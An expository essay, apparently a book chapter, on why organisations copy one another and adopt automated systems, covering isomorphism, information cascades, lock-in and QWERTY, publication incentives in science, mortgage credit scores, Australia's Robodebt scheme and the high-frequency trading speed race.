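Organisations often copy one another without good evidence that the practices they copy work. A head teacher seldom knows whether their school's methods work better than those of the school down the road. The people who pay for the school usually don't know either, so they judge it partly by whether it looks like a proper school. Practices can therefore spread without anyone showing that they work. A practice can also last because many people already use it, or become common because it raises a number that funders reward.

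### Safety departments and unread forecasts

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that much of an organisation's formal structure, meaning the departments, posts and procedures on its chart, exists because courts, funders and the public expect it. They distinguished this structure from what staff do each day. They called the expectations "myths", meaning that people accept them without checking what they do for the work, though a myth in this sense may be true. Most theorists in the 1970s thought that formal organisation had spread because it coordinates complicated work well, but researchers who watched organisations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and did not carry out many of the decisions.

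A company without a safety department risks being charged with negligence, so it sets one up and hangs No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them. Another company employs economists whose analyses "no one may read, understand, or believe". The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can use them to show that they made the decision prudently.

Spending on such departments can turn into a positional arms race, like the one over hockey helmets. If hospitals compete for a fixed pool of grants, each may keep a planning office that improves nothing, because closing it would mean losing grants to rivals. All the hospitals would be better off if none of them had a planning office.

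The structures that organisations are expected to have can also get in the way of their work. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations cope by *decoupling*, or keeping the official structure without using it to control what staff do. Managers avoid close inspection and trust people to do their jobs. An American school district, for example, has to follow detailed rules about who counts as a qualified teacher and what counts as a course. If it follows them, it gets its funding almost automatically, whether or not the pupils learn much. A private school could try something different, but to be accepted it would have to resemble the public schools so closely that it would gain little.

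The theory applies best where results are hard to judge, as in schools, research units and government offices. It applies less well to manufacturers such as carmakers, because customers can inspect a car and a court can find it defective.

Meyer and Rowan also claimed that organisations with the expected structures attract more resources and are more likely to survive. That would be a form of selection based on approval rather than profit. Their article gave examples but no measurements, though later researchers have found some support for the claim. James Westphal and Edward Zajac reported in 1998 that share prices rose when large American companies announced long-term incentive plans for their executives, even at companies that then made little use of the plans.

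### Why organisations in one field grow alike

The sociologist Max Weber compared bureaucracy to an iron cage and thought competition between firms was a major cause of it. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (2000) argue that the state and the professions have since replaced the market as the main cause of bureaucracy. They also argue that managers in a field who try to improve their organisations end up making them more alike. They call this *institutional isomorphism* and attribute it to coercive, mimetic and normative pressure.

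Coercive pressure comes from governments and from anyone else an organisation depends on. A charity hires an accountant because tax law requires proper accounts. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that seem successful. When Japan's rulers set out to modernise the country in the late nineteenth century, they sent officials to study the courts and police of France and the navy and postal system of Britain. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Hospital administrators who trained on similar courses and read the same journals tend to run hospitals in similar ways.

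These pressures often act together. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes WNET, an American public television station with many small, independent departments. Consultants recommended a more top-down structure that would make the station seem modern, and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster. According to the 1983 article, the executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, since it duplicated some services, but they expected it to impress the companies they wanted as sponsors and partners.

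Copying is often sensible, because it is easier than finding out for oneself. But it can prevent a group from using what its members know. Economists call the result an *information cascade*, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a well-known model of it in 1992. Suppose hospitals decide one after another whether to buy a new records system, which is as likely to be bad as good. Each runs a trial that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and each can see what earlier hospitals decided but not how their trials went. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a hospital goes by its own trial.

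If the first two hospitals buy the system, the third can infer that both of their trials went well. Even if its own trial went badly, two good results outweigh one bad one, so it buys too. The fourth hospital learns nothing from the third's purchase, because the third would have bought the system either way. The fourth therefore has the same evidence as the third and makes the same choice, as does every hospital after it. If the system is bad, the chance that the first two trials both go well is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. A hundred hospitals may then be using a bad system because of two trials. Managers who adopt AI because their rivals have done so may be making the same kind of inference.

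Cascades are fragile, since one hospital that publishes its trial can lead the next to decide differently. Other organisations also conform less than the theory of isomorphism implies. Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac followed 631 private liberal arts colleges in the United States from 1971 to 1986. The prestigious view was that such colleges should not offer vocational courses, but many added them when students wanted them, because colleges live largely on fees. The colleges became less alike, and most did not imitate the most prestigious ones. Those that added vocational courses did not suffer for it and often gained students.

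### Do organisations change, or do new ones replace them?

Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that organisations change enough for imitation to explain much. In a 1977 article they founded *population ecology*, which studies organisations of one type as a biologist studies a species. They asked why there are so many kinds of organisation, and answered that each kind has its own history of founding and failure. DiMaggio and Powell later asked instead why organisations are so similar.

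Hannan and Freeman argued that organisations find it hard to change. A firm can't easily recover money it has spent on a plant or on training. Its managers know only part of what is happening outside, and any reorganisation threatens somebody's budget. In 1984 they added that selection favours organisations that change little. Customers and lenders prefer an organisation that does the same thing reliably and can account for it, which requires settled routines. An organisation that alters its core activities loses that reliability for a time and faces something like a newcomer's risk of failing.

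The two theories can explain the same trend differently. Suppose 20 of a country's 100 newspapers are free, and ten years later 60 are. Perhaps 40 publishers copied the successful free papers and stopped charging. Or perhaps no publisher changed anything, but 40 paid papers closed and 40 new free ones opened. The national totals are the same in both cases, so finding out which happened requires a record of each newspaper.

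Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett studied about a thousand Finnish newspapers, some dating from the eighteenth century. In 1993 they reported that a major change, such as a change in content, raised a newspaper's immediate risk of closing, but that the added risk faded over time. This fits the theory, although a newspaper that is already losing readers has more reason to change, which would produce some of the same pattern.

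By then many ecologists had accepted that changes within existing organisations matter as much as founding and failure. The two accounts also overlap, because founders copy too. A new free newspaper adds to the population, but its founder may have taken the idea from a paper in the next city.

### How civil service reform spread through American cities

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied civil service reform in American cities between 1880 and 1935 to find out when organisations stop adopting a practice because they need it and start adopting it because it is expected. Before reform, politicians gave city jobs to their supporters. Civil service rules required applicants to pass examinations and made it harder for officials to dismiss staff for political reasons.

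Some states, including New York and Massachusetts, required their cities to adopt civil service rules, and there the reform spread quickly. Elsewhere each city decided for itself, and the reform spread gradually. Among these cities, local conditions such as size and a large immigrant population predicted which ones adopted early. Tolbert and Zucker took these conditions as signs of a practical need, or of conflict between middle-class reformers and political machines that relied on immigrant voters. Over time, the same conditions became weaker predictors, until they hardly predicted adoption at all. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that later cities adopted the rules because people had come to regard them as part of proper city government.

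The study became a standard reference for the claim that early adopters seek results and late adopters seek respectability. But it inferred the wish for respectability from the failure of other explanations, without measuring it directly. Local needs could have stopped predicting adoption for several other reasons. Once most of the cities with a strong need had adopted the rules, the remaining cities would have differed less from one another, so any effect of need would have been harder to detect. Later cities could also borrow examinations that earlier ones had developed, which made reform worthwhile even where the need was modest. City employees, who stood to gain secure jobs, could also press for the reform where they were numerous and organised.

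The account of the early adopters is also open to question. Kuipers and Sahn, in *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform*, used records of all municipal employees from 1850 to 1940 to test the common view that reformers mainly wanted to remove immigrants from city jobs. They found no sign that immigrants' share of those jobs fell after reform. White immigrants gained jobs, and Irish immigrants gained the most. Reformers may have wanted a result they didn't get, so this evidence doesn't establish their motives. But it weakens the claim that cities with many immigrants adopted the rules because the rules did what reformers there needed.

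In 1997 Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell examined how more than 2,700 American hospitals used total quality management, a set of methods for reducing errors and waste. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own problems, while later ones tended to adopt the standard version, which brought them approval but smaller gains in efficiency. These findings support Tolbert and Zucker's general idea with evidence of what adopters did and how they fared, which adoption dates alone cannot show.

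### When the first few choices decide the rest

A city that adopts civil service rules late gains respectability because many other cities already have them. With many technologies, joining the majority has more concrete benefits, such as more spare parts and more people who can do repairs. *Lock-in* occurs when a practice persists because many already use it, even if another would now work better. The economist Brian Arthur analysed how it begins in a 1989 article.

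Suppose two new technologies, A and B, compete for users. Half of all adopters value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everyone who adopts it later. People choose in turn, and each person is equally likely to be of either type.

| A's lead over B in adopters | How much more A is worth to someone who prefers A | How much more A is worth to someone who prefers B |
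|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 | 52 | 48 |

While the lead is small, each person chooses according to taste. When A leads by two, a person who prefers B finds the two equally good, and we can assume that he still picks B. Once A leads by three, even people who prefer B do better to choose A, so B never gains another user. If B gets three ahead first, the same happens in reverse. Until either option leads by three, the lead moves up or down by one at random, as in Borel's coin-tossing, and it takes on average 3 × 3, or nine, adoptions to reach three. In a market of a million people, the winner may therefore depend on the order in which the first nine or so arrived.

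Nobody could have predicted the winner from people's tastes or from the qualities of A and B, which are evenly matched. The result also becomes harder to reverse as A's lead grows. When A leads by 3, a subsidy of just over 1 would persuade someone who prefers B to choose it, but when A leads by 50, the subsidy would have to be more than 48.

Lock-in does no harm in this example. After 100 adoptions of A, a newcomer who prefers B gets a payoff of 108 from A. He would have got only 60 from B if the market had split evenly, so he gains from the standard even though it isn't the one he wanted. If earlier adopters added nothing to a technology's value, both technologies would survive with about half the market each.

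Now suppose that each adopter adds 2 to B's value but still only 1 to A's. B will be much better for everyone once it has enough users. But if the first three people prefer A, then A is worth 11 to the next person who prefers B, while B, with no users, is worth 10. He chooses A, and so does everyone after him. Across all possible orders of arrival, A wins one time in five. After 100 adoptions of A, the next person gets 108 or 110 from it, depending on his tastes. He would have got 208 or 210 if those 100 people had adopted B, but each of them chose the technology that was worth more to him at the time.

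The worse technology can win only if people cannot agree on a joint choice and no one has both the means and the motive to support the better technology, B, through its early stages. Arthur recognised that a company that owned B might sell it cheaply at first, hoping to recover the money later.

### The case of the typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he asked why the top row of letters on English-language keyboards still starts with QWERTY. Christopher Sholes and his associates arranged the letters in the 1860s and 1870s, partly to stop the metal type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Later machines didn't need this precaution, but by then touch typists had learned the layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to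 learn it.

In the 1930s August Dvorak, an American professor of education, patented a keyboard layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. Hardly anyone switched to it, although US Navy experiments that David cited indicated that retrained typists' greater speed would repay the cost of training within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy had measured starting speeds differently for the groups of typists it compared, which favoured the Dvorak keyboard. Dvorak had served in the Navy as an expert on such questions, and he stood to profit from his patent. In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful test for the US government. Ten typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When they then kept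 practising alongside typists who had stayed with QWERTY, the QWERTY typists improved more.

Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out a problem with David's claim about the Navy experiments. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have retrained its typists and kept the profit without waiting for others to switch, so it is hard to explain why none did. Lock-in is more plausible when the alternative offers only a modest gain, or when users benefit only if others switch too.

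In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that writers on lock-in tend to combine. The first is that an early accident may decide between two equally good standards. The second is that people may choose a technology that later turns out to be inferior, which is regrettable but not a mistake given what they knew. The third is that people may end up with an inferior technology even though they could have recognised the better one and reached it at a cost lower than its benefits. Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that nobody had documented a convincing case of it.

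Their test is demanding, because the cost of switching is part of what keeps a practice in place, but it is the right test for anyone who proposes to change a practice. David's example, the QWERTY keyboard, doesn't pass it. QWERTY may have won by historical accident, but the evidence that people would type much faster on another keyboard is weak.

Railways show more clearly how a standard can become a burden. Most lines in the American South had rails five feet apart, while lines in the North mostly used a gauge about three inches narrower. Where the two met, workers had to move freight to other cars or change the wheels. No southern company could gain much by converting alone, because it would have been cut off from its southern neighbours. In 1886 the companies agreed on a date, and over about two days at the start of June they moved one rail inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track.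 They could do this because there were few of them and they already had an association in which to plan it, whereas there were millions of typists with no such body.

### Laboratories that publish more

A railway company could measure what its old gauge cost, but many institutions pursue aims that nobody can measure directly. Their funders and employers therefore rely on a proxy, a number they expect to rise and fall with the real aim. Markets that select on profit raise a similar problem when profit comes from something other than efficiency. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, 2016) models what selection on a proxy could do to science.

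Their model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Only positive results bring publications. Each laboratory has a certain *power*, W, the chance that it will confirm a hypothesis that is true. It also puts a certain effort, e, into each study, on a scale from 1 to 100. Its chance of wrongly confirming a false hypothesis is

W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

More effort therefore means fewer false results but also fewer studies. In each period, a laboratory with effort e starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e. With power fixed at 0.8, the formulas give the following values for a careful and a careless laboratory.

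| Over 100 periods | Careful (effort 75) | Careless (effort 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62.5 | 100 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis passes | 5% | 67% |
| True findings | 5 | 8 |
| False findings | about 3 | 60 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the careful one. It even produces a few more true findings, but readers can't tell them from the false ones.

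Selection then works on these differences. In each period one of the older laboratories closes. Among ten laboratories chosen at random, the one with the most credit for publications founds a new laboratory, which copies its methods with small random changes, much as a successful professor's students take his habits to their first jobs. Because scientists work as their teachers did, and the teachers with the most publications have the most students, average effort falls over the generations until it is close to the minimum. Nobody in the model cheats or knows that carelessness leads to more publications.

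Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies and imposed a heavy penalty when a result failed to replicate. Effort still declined, though more slowly. Careless laboratories lost the most if their results happened to be checked, but a few escaped. Because only the top scorer in each sample founded a new laboratory, those few were enough to pass on their methods.

The decline in the model follows from its assumptions, so the important question is how well they describe real science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering about six decades. On average, studies had only a 24 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved even though methodologists had been complaining about it since the 1960s. That is good evidence that the complaints had little effect. But the model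 predicts that methods get worse, and power stayed about level, so something other than selection may have kept it low, such as the low cost and speed of small studies.

The assumption that weak findings bring their authors credit has better support. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that papers whose findings later failed to replicate received more citations than papers whose findings held up. They suggested that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results.

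Smaldino and McElreath's model also assumes that laboratories can't choose which hypotheses to test. In a 2021 model by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, laboratories can spend effort on theory to find hypotheses that are more likely to be true. High standards can then survive selection even without replication, because a laboratory that starts with good hypotheses has less need of false positives to get published. So pressure to publish doesn't have to ruin a field, and it should do the most damage where theory offers little guidance about what to test.

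Psychologists have also changed some of their practices since failed replications embarrassed the field in the early 2010s. Chris Fraley and colleagues found that typical sample sizes in journals of social and personality psychology grew between 2011 and 2019, which the simple model would not predict. Some journals now offer *registered reports*, in which editors accept or reject a study on its question and methods before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared these reports with ordinary psychology papers in 2021. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Some of the gap may be due to researchers choosing the new format for riskier ideas, but scientists who use it no longer need a positive result to get published.

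## What pushes institutions to hand decisions to automated systems?

Suppose most banks in a country let software decide who gets a loan. Several of the processes described so far could have produced that result.

Software that decides loan applications could spread through selection if the banks that had it made more profit and grew while the others shrank, even if no bank ever changed its methods. In a strategic response, a bank buys the software because a rival did. Once the rival answers applicants within an hour, a bank that takes a week loses customers. In imitation, one of the sources of institutional isomorphism, a bank can't judge the software and buys it because respected banks have it. A regulator, funder, insurer or dominant buyer may also mandate the software.

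| Explanation | Who adopts | What happens to those who adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Nobody needs to switch, because non-users shrink or close | They grow faster than non-users |
| Strategic response | Firms whose direct rivals have adopted | They do better than if they had refused, but perhaps no better than before anyone adopted |
| Imitation | Firms that see similar or respected organisations adopt, whether or not they compete with them | Late adopters gain little or nothing |
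| Mandate | Those subject to the requirement, soon after it begins | They keep their funding, customers or licence, whether or not the system improves their work |

An institution can buy an automated system for several reasons at once. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), an interviewee at a software company said that competitors, customers and partners all asked why it wasn't adopting AI at "full speed", while compliance rules held it back. A large enough customer can require the company to adopt AI.

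### When more arrives than people can read

An institution can be pushed to automate decisions even when it has no rival. Suppose five planning officials each spend 40 hours a week reading letters of objection to building projects, and each letter takes half an hour. They can read 400 letters a week. If residents start writing their letters with software and 2,000 arrive each week, the officials have six minutes for each. The office could hire 20 more people or let software decide which letters a person reads.

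The software may read less well than an official who has half an hour, but better than one who has six minutes. Park (2026) argues more generally in *Behavioural feasible set* that AI appeals to organisations even when it is inaccurate, because managers' attention is scarce. Recruiters also run short of attention when applicants use software to apply for hundreds of jobs.

An overloaded institution can sometimes turn work away instead of automating. In February 2023 the American science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories for several weeks after hundreds of machine-written ones arrived. It could do this because a magazine needs only a few stories, but a court or a benefits office has to deal with every application, so it has fewer ways to avoid automating.

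### What do the adoption figures measure?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 the question was about using AI "in producing goods or services", and the bureau then changed it to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some people who answered no were using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. The new wording almost doubled reported use, according to a government working paper reported by TechInformed. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a false jump in adoption, and Poleg plots them with a visible break.

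Under the survey question's old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Growth may then have stalled. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the share weighted by employment had fallen by one percentage point to 11 per cent. Under the new wording, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17 to 20 per cent of firms from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees.

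Selection can't explain growth of 68 per cent in a year in the share of firms using AI. If the rise had come only from non-users going out of business, about 40 per cent of all firms would have had to close. New firms that used AI from the start may have contributed, but to produce the whole rise they would have had to use it far more often than established firms do. Most of the growth must have come from existing firms that started using AI.

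These figures are also a poor measure of automated decision-making. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a special supplement to the same survey, found that 66 per cent of firms with AI used it only to assist with tasks. If 18 per cent of firms use AI, no more than about 6 per cent use it for anything more. But the survey may miss some software that makes decisions, because it is too simple for its owners to call it AI.

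### Do the users pull ahead?

Several studies have found that firms with AI do better than firms without it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists one by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, who found that American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products. A second study, which covered European and American firms from 2019 to 2024, found that AI raised output per worker by about 4 per cent.

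Some evidence, though, suggests that companies were sometimes successful before they adopted AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that public companies with higher revenue per employee were somewhat more likely to buy the business version of ChatGPT later, though not in every version of the test. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large companies' AI use with their stock-market value relative to their assets. The link was much weaker when comparing different years at the same company, which suggests that highly valued companies were already more likely to adopt AI.

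Even if AI caused the whole 4 per cent gain, selection would be slow. If plants responded as American factories did in the 2000s, a 4 per cent lead would add less than one percentage point a year to a plant's growth, even at a young high-tech firm.

Many firms report no productivity gain from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

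That looks like imitation, since most users adopted something that has not yet visibly helped them, but a new system may also take years to show benefits. One of the studies in *From the firm- to the application-level* found that older American factories lost money when they first adopted AI and gained later. To show that late adopters were merely copying, researchers would need to compare early and late adopters the same number of years after adoption.

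Firms' own explanations don't settle the matter either. The working paper that TechInformed reported on compared firms' stated reasons for using AI in 2016–18 with how their industries later developed. Industries whose firms had wanted to automate labour did not show a significant relative fall in labour's contribution to growth.

### Telling firms what their rivals are doing

Firms in one industry may adopt AI at about the same time because they watch one another, or because the same new product suits them all. Economists have tried to separate these causes by telling randomly chosen firms what similar firms were doing.

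*Innovation without borders*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, run in late 2025 with 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries. Each firm first guessed how many firms of its own size and sector had invested in AI, and most guessed too low. The researchers then gave half the firms the real figures. Those firms planned to put 10.13 per cent of their next year's investment into AI, compared with 8.33 per cent for the rest.

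Only the news about firms in the same country clearly changed how much firms planned to invest in AI. A firm raised the AI share of its planned investment by 0.57 percentage points for each additional percentage point of domestic firms it expected to invest in AI. Expectations about foreign firms had no statistically significant effect.

This is what we would expect if firms were responding strategically and domestic firms were their closer rivals. But firms could also be learning from each other. A Greek hotel may think another Greek hotel's investment is better evidence of whether AI would be profitable in Greece than a German hotel's. Baumann and colleagues looked for signs of rivalry by comparing markets. The effect was about twice as large where many firms competed as where a few dominated. This suggests rivalry, but they warn that the estimate for the competitive markets is unreliable.

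In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on about 3,000 Italian firms, asking about both AI and robots, and got different results. Firms that learned how many competitors had adopted these technologies became 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots. Their plans for AI did not change significantly, although the study could have missed a modest effect. The response was somewhat larger in markets with few competitors, the reverse of the European pattern, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

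Both experiments measured plans, whereas Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, tracked what German firms did over a year. According to the design he registered in *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), one group read about studies in which AI had raised productivity, and another learned how common AI was in its own industry. Firms became more optimistic about AI's productivity, and where the respondent had the authority to decide, they were more likely to have adopted it a year later.

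News about competitors had a different effect. Firms that already used AI cut their prices, a strategic response that doesn't spread AI. Firms that didn't use it became more optimistic about their business, which is hard to explain if they feared falling behind. So there is good evidence that firms' plans can depend on what similar firms do, but less evidence that fear of losing to those firms is the reason.

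### How mortgage lenders came to use credit scores

Mandates are easier to identify because somebody issues them on a particular date. American mortgage lending is an example. In 1989 Fair Isaac introduced a general-purpose credit score, now known as FICO. This three-digit number uses a person's borrowing record to predict how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments. Credit card companies already relied on scoring, but most mortgage lenders still had underwriters read and judge each application.

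In 1995, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, urged lenders to use credit scores. Both also introduced software that assessed applications. Lenders sell their mortgages to get money for new loans, so few could ignore what the two biggest buyers wanted. Freddie Mac advised lenders to give applicants with scores above 660 only a basic review and to be cautious about those below 620.

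If mortgage lenders were following the credit-score cutoffs of the investors who bought their loans, their behaviour should change abruptly at those cutoffs, even though a borrower who scores 619 is hardly riskier than one who scores 620. Benjamin Keys and colleagues reported in 2010 that investors bought far more loans just above 620 than just below it. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, apparently because lenders had checked those borrowers less carefully.

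Keys and colleagues thought lenders were less careful with applicants above the 620 cutoff because they expected to sell those loans. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed this in 2014. They found the same jump in defaults among loans that lenders were no more likely to sell above the cutoff than below it. They concluded that lenders had adopted the cutoff from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidance as a general rule for how closely to check an applicant, even for loans they meant to keep.

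Some lenders would probably have adopted scores anyway. Researchers at Freddie Mac reported in 2002 that their employer's software predicted defaults better than underwriters did and approved more applicants. The buyers' requirements better explain why adoption came when it did and why lenders all used scores from one company. VantageScore, a rival score, has existed since 2006, and lenders have used it for other kinds of credit. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept requiring FICO scores until July 2025, when the head of their federal regulator announced that lenders could use VantageScore too.

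### Robodebt

A benefits office doesn't compete for clients, so market selection can't explain why it automates. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows other reasons an office might do so. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, questioned the ministers and officials responsible and published its report in July 2023.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services had used computers to compare the income people reported with their tax records. These checks created more work than staff could do, flagging about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year when staff could investigate only about 20,000.

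Under Robodebt, which began as a trial in 2015, the department spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded money back if the person couldn't show that this was wrong. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, then claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record showed A$13,000, which the software treated as A$500 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden income for six months. At its peak, the scheme started about as many cases in a week as staff had previously handled in a year.

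The commission traced the scheme to particular decisions. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. Early in 2015, Human Services officials proposed the scheme to the social services minister, Scott Morrison, and noted that the law might have to change. The version that went to Cabinet stated that no change was needed and put the savings at more than A$1 billion. The commission found that the head of Human Services knew this version was misleading and kept silent, and that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding about him.

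The scheme continued after tribunal members ruled against averaging in individual cases. In November 2019, the government finally conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. According to the commission's report, the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

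Officials were under pressure because ministers wanted savings for the budget and the department couldn't investigate most of the discrepancies it found. But nobody required it to average people's incomes. Its staff could have kept checking payslips in the cases that looked most serious, which would have been lawful but would have saved less. Governments rarely hold royal commissions into successful systems, so Robodebt doesn't show how public agencies usually come to automate.

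### Does pressure excuse the people who decide?

Cases like Robodebt support the objection that explaining outcomes by impersonal pressure can excuse decisions somebody made. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers make it easier to avoid blame, partly because many people contribute to a system and partly because people can blame the machine. Institutions can also avoid blame by saying that competition forced them to act.

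In an interview for *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026), Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, called the deployment of AI a prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-party example of a social dilemma. She said that an employer that stops alone has in effect surrendered, but also that an employer can't blame the vendor when a system goes wrong. These views are compatible, because an employer that has to adopt something can still choose what to buy and which decisions to keep for its staff.

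The choice of vendor matters because managers can rewrite a system's instructions but usually can't undo the vendor's training. Park tested language models on business decisions and compared versions of Llama from before and after Meta trained it towards values such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less willing to change its recommendation when the circumstances changed. Managers are still responsible for deciding whether a system with such limits should advise on a particular matter.

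How far the objection applies depends on what the decision-maker could have done. It barely applies to a small mortgage lender in the late 1990s that would have lost its main source of money by refusing to use credit scores. It applies more to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which chose the requirement and could have changed it, although they may have had good reasons for it. It applies fully to the officials behind Robodebt, who had legal advice against the scheme and a lawful alternative.

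Most firms that adopt AI are somewhere between the small lender and the Robodebt officials. About four in five American firms told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they weren't using it. The survey doesn't count firms that have already closed, and the pressure may grow, but if refusing AI usually put firms out of business, so many non-users could not still be operating. A manager who says the firm had no choice should therefore be able to name the customers, funding or licence it would have lost.

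## What happened when trading and pricing were automated?

Share trading and price setting have the longest record of competition between automated systems. Automation has caused opposite problems in the two. Trading firms compete so hard to be first that they spend heavily on gains in speed that cancel out. Sellers' pricing programs sometimes compete too little, so customers pay more.

### Why a few microseconds are worth money

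An exchange keeps unfilled offers to buy and sell in a list called an order book. Many of these offers come from *market makers*, firms that stand ready to trade with anyone and earn the difference between their buying and selling prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share for £99.99 and to sell one for £100.01. Then a share index jumps in Chicago, and the share is now worth £100.05.

Ten equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the jump at the same moment. The market maker's selling price is now too low, so the firm sends a message to cancel its offer. The other nine send orders to buy at £100.01. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so the market maker has a one in ten chance of cancelling in time. If it fails, a rival buys the share for four pence less than it is worth. Traders call this *latency arbitrage*, where latency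 is the delay before a firm reacts.

None of the ten firms knows anything that the others don't. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traced the profit to the design of the exchange. The exchange accepts messages at any instant and processes them one by one, so one firm wins even if all ten react at exactly the same time. Market makers cover their expected losses by setting their buying and selling prices further apart, and every investor who trades with them pays the difference.

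A firm that became slightly faster than the other nine would win nearly every time, so each firm has a reason to buy faster cables. Once they have all bought them, they are level again. This is a positional arms race, like the one in which hockey players go without helmets to gain an advantage.

Budish and colleagues measured the race using a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two prices move together almost perfectly from minute to minute, but hardly at all over a single millisecond, because one price changes before the other. The typical gap that a trader could exploit lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from a gap stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded.

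In Hayek's tin example, traders who ship tin to the port with the higher price narrow the price gap between the two ports. In the speed race, firms competed to collect the profit from each price gap, but their competition did not shrink that profit. Budish and colleagues estimated it at about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments. In 2010 a company opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area that had cost about $300 million and shortened the round trip by around three milliseconds. Networks of microwave towers soon made the cable obsolete for the fastest traders.

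### Counting the losers

One pair of investments doesn't show how much the race costs the whole market, and neither do ordinary exchange records, which leave out orders that arrive too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, which a British regulator had required the exchange to hand over. The roughly 2.2 billion messages included the exchange's replies to firms that had failed to buy or cancel. The paper counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

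The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but got through first because of random delays inside the exchange's system. Races made up 22 per cent of the trading volume in these shares. Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses.

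The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in a fifth of the races, judged by the price a second later. But there were a great many races, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage works like a tax of about half a basis point (a two-hundredth of one per cent) on other trading. An investor who buys £10,000 of shares pays around £3 in trading costs, about 50 pence of it because of the races. Without them, the cost would be about 17 per cent lower.

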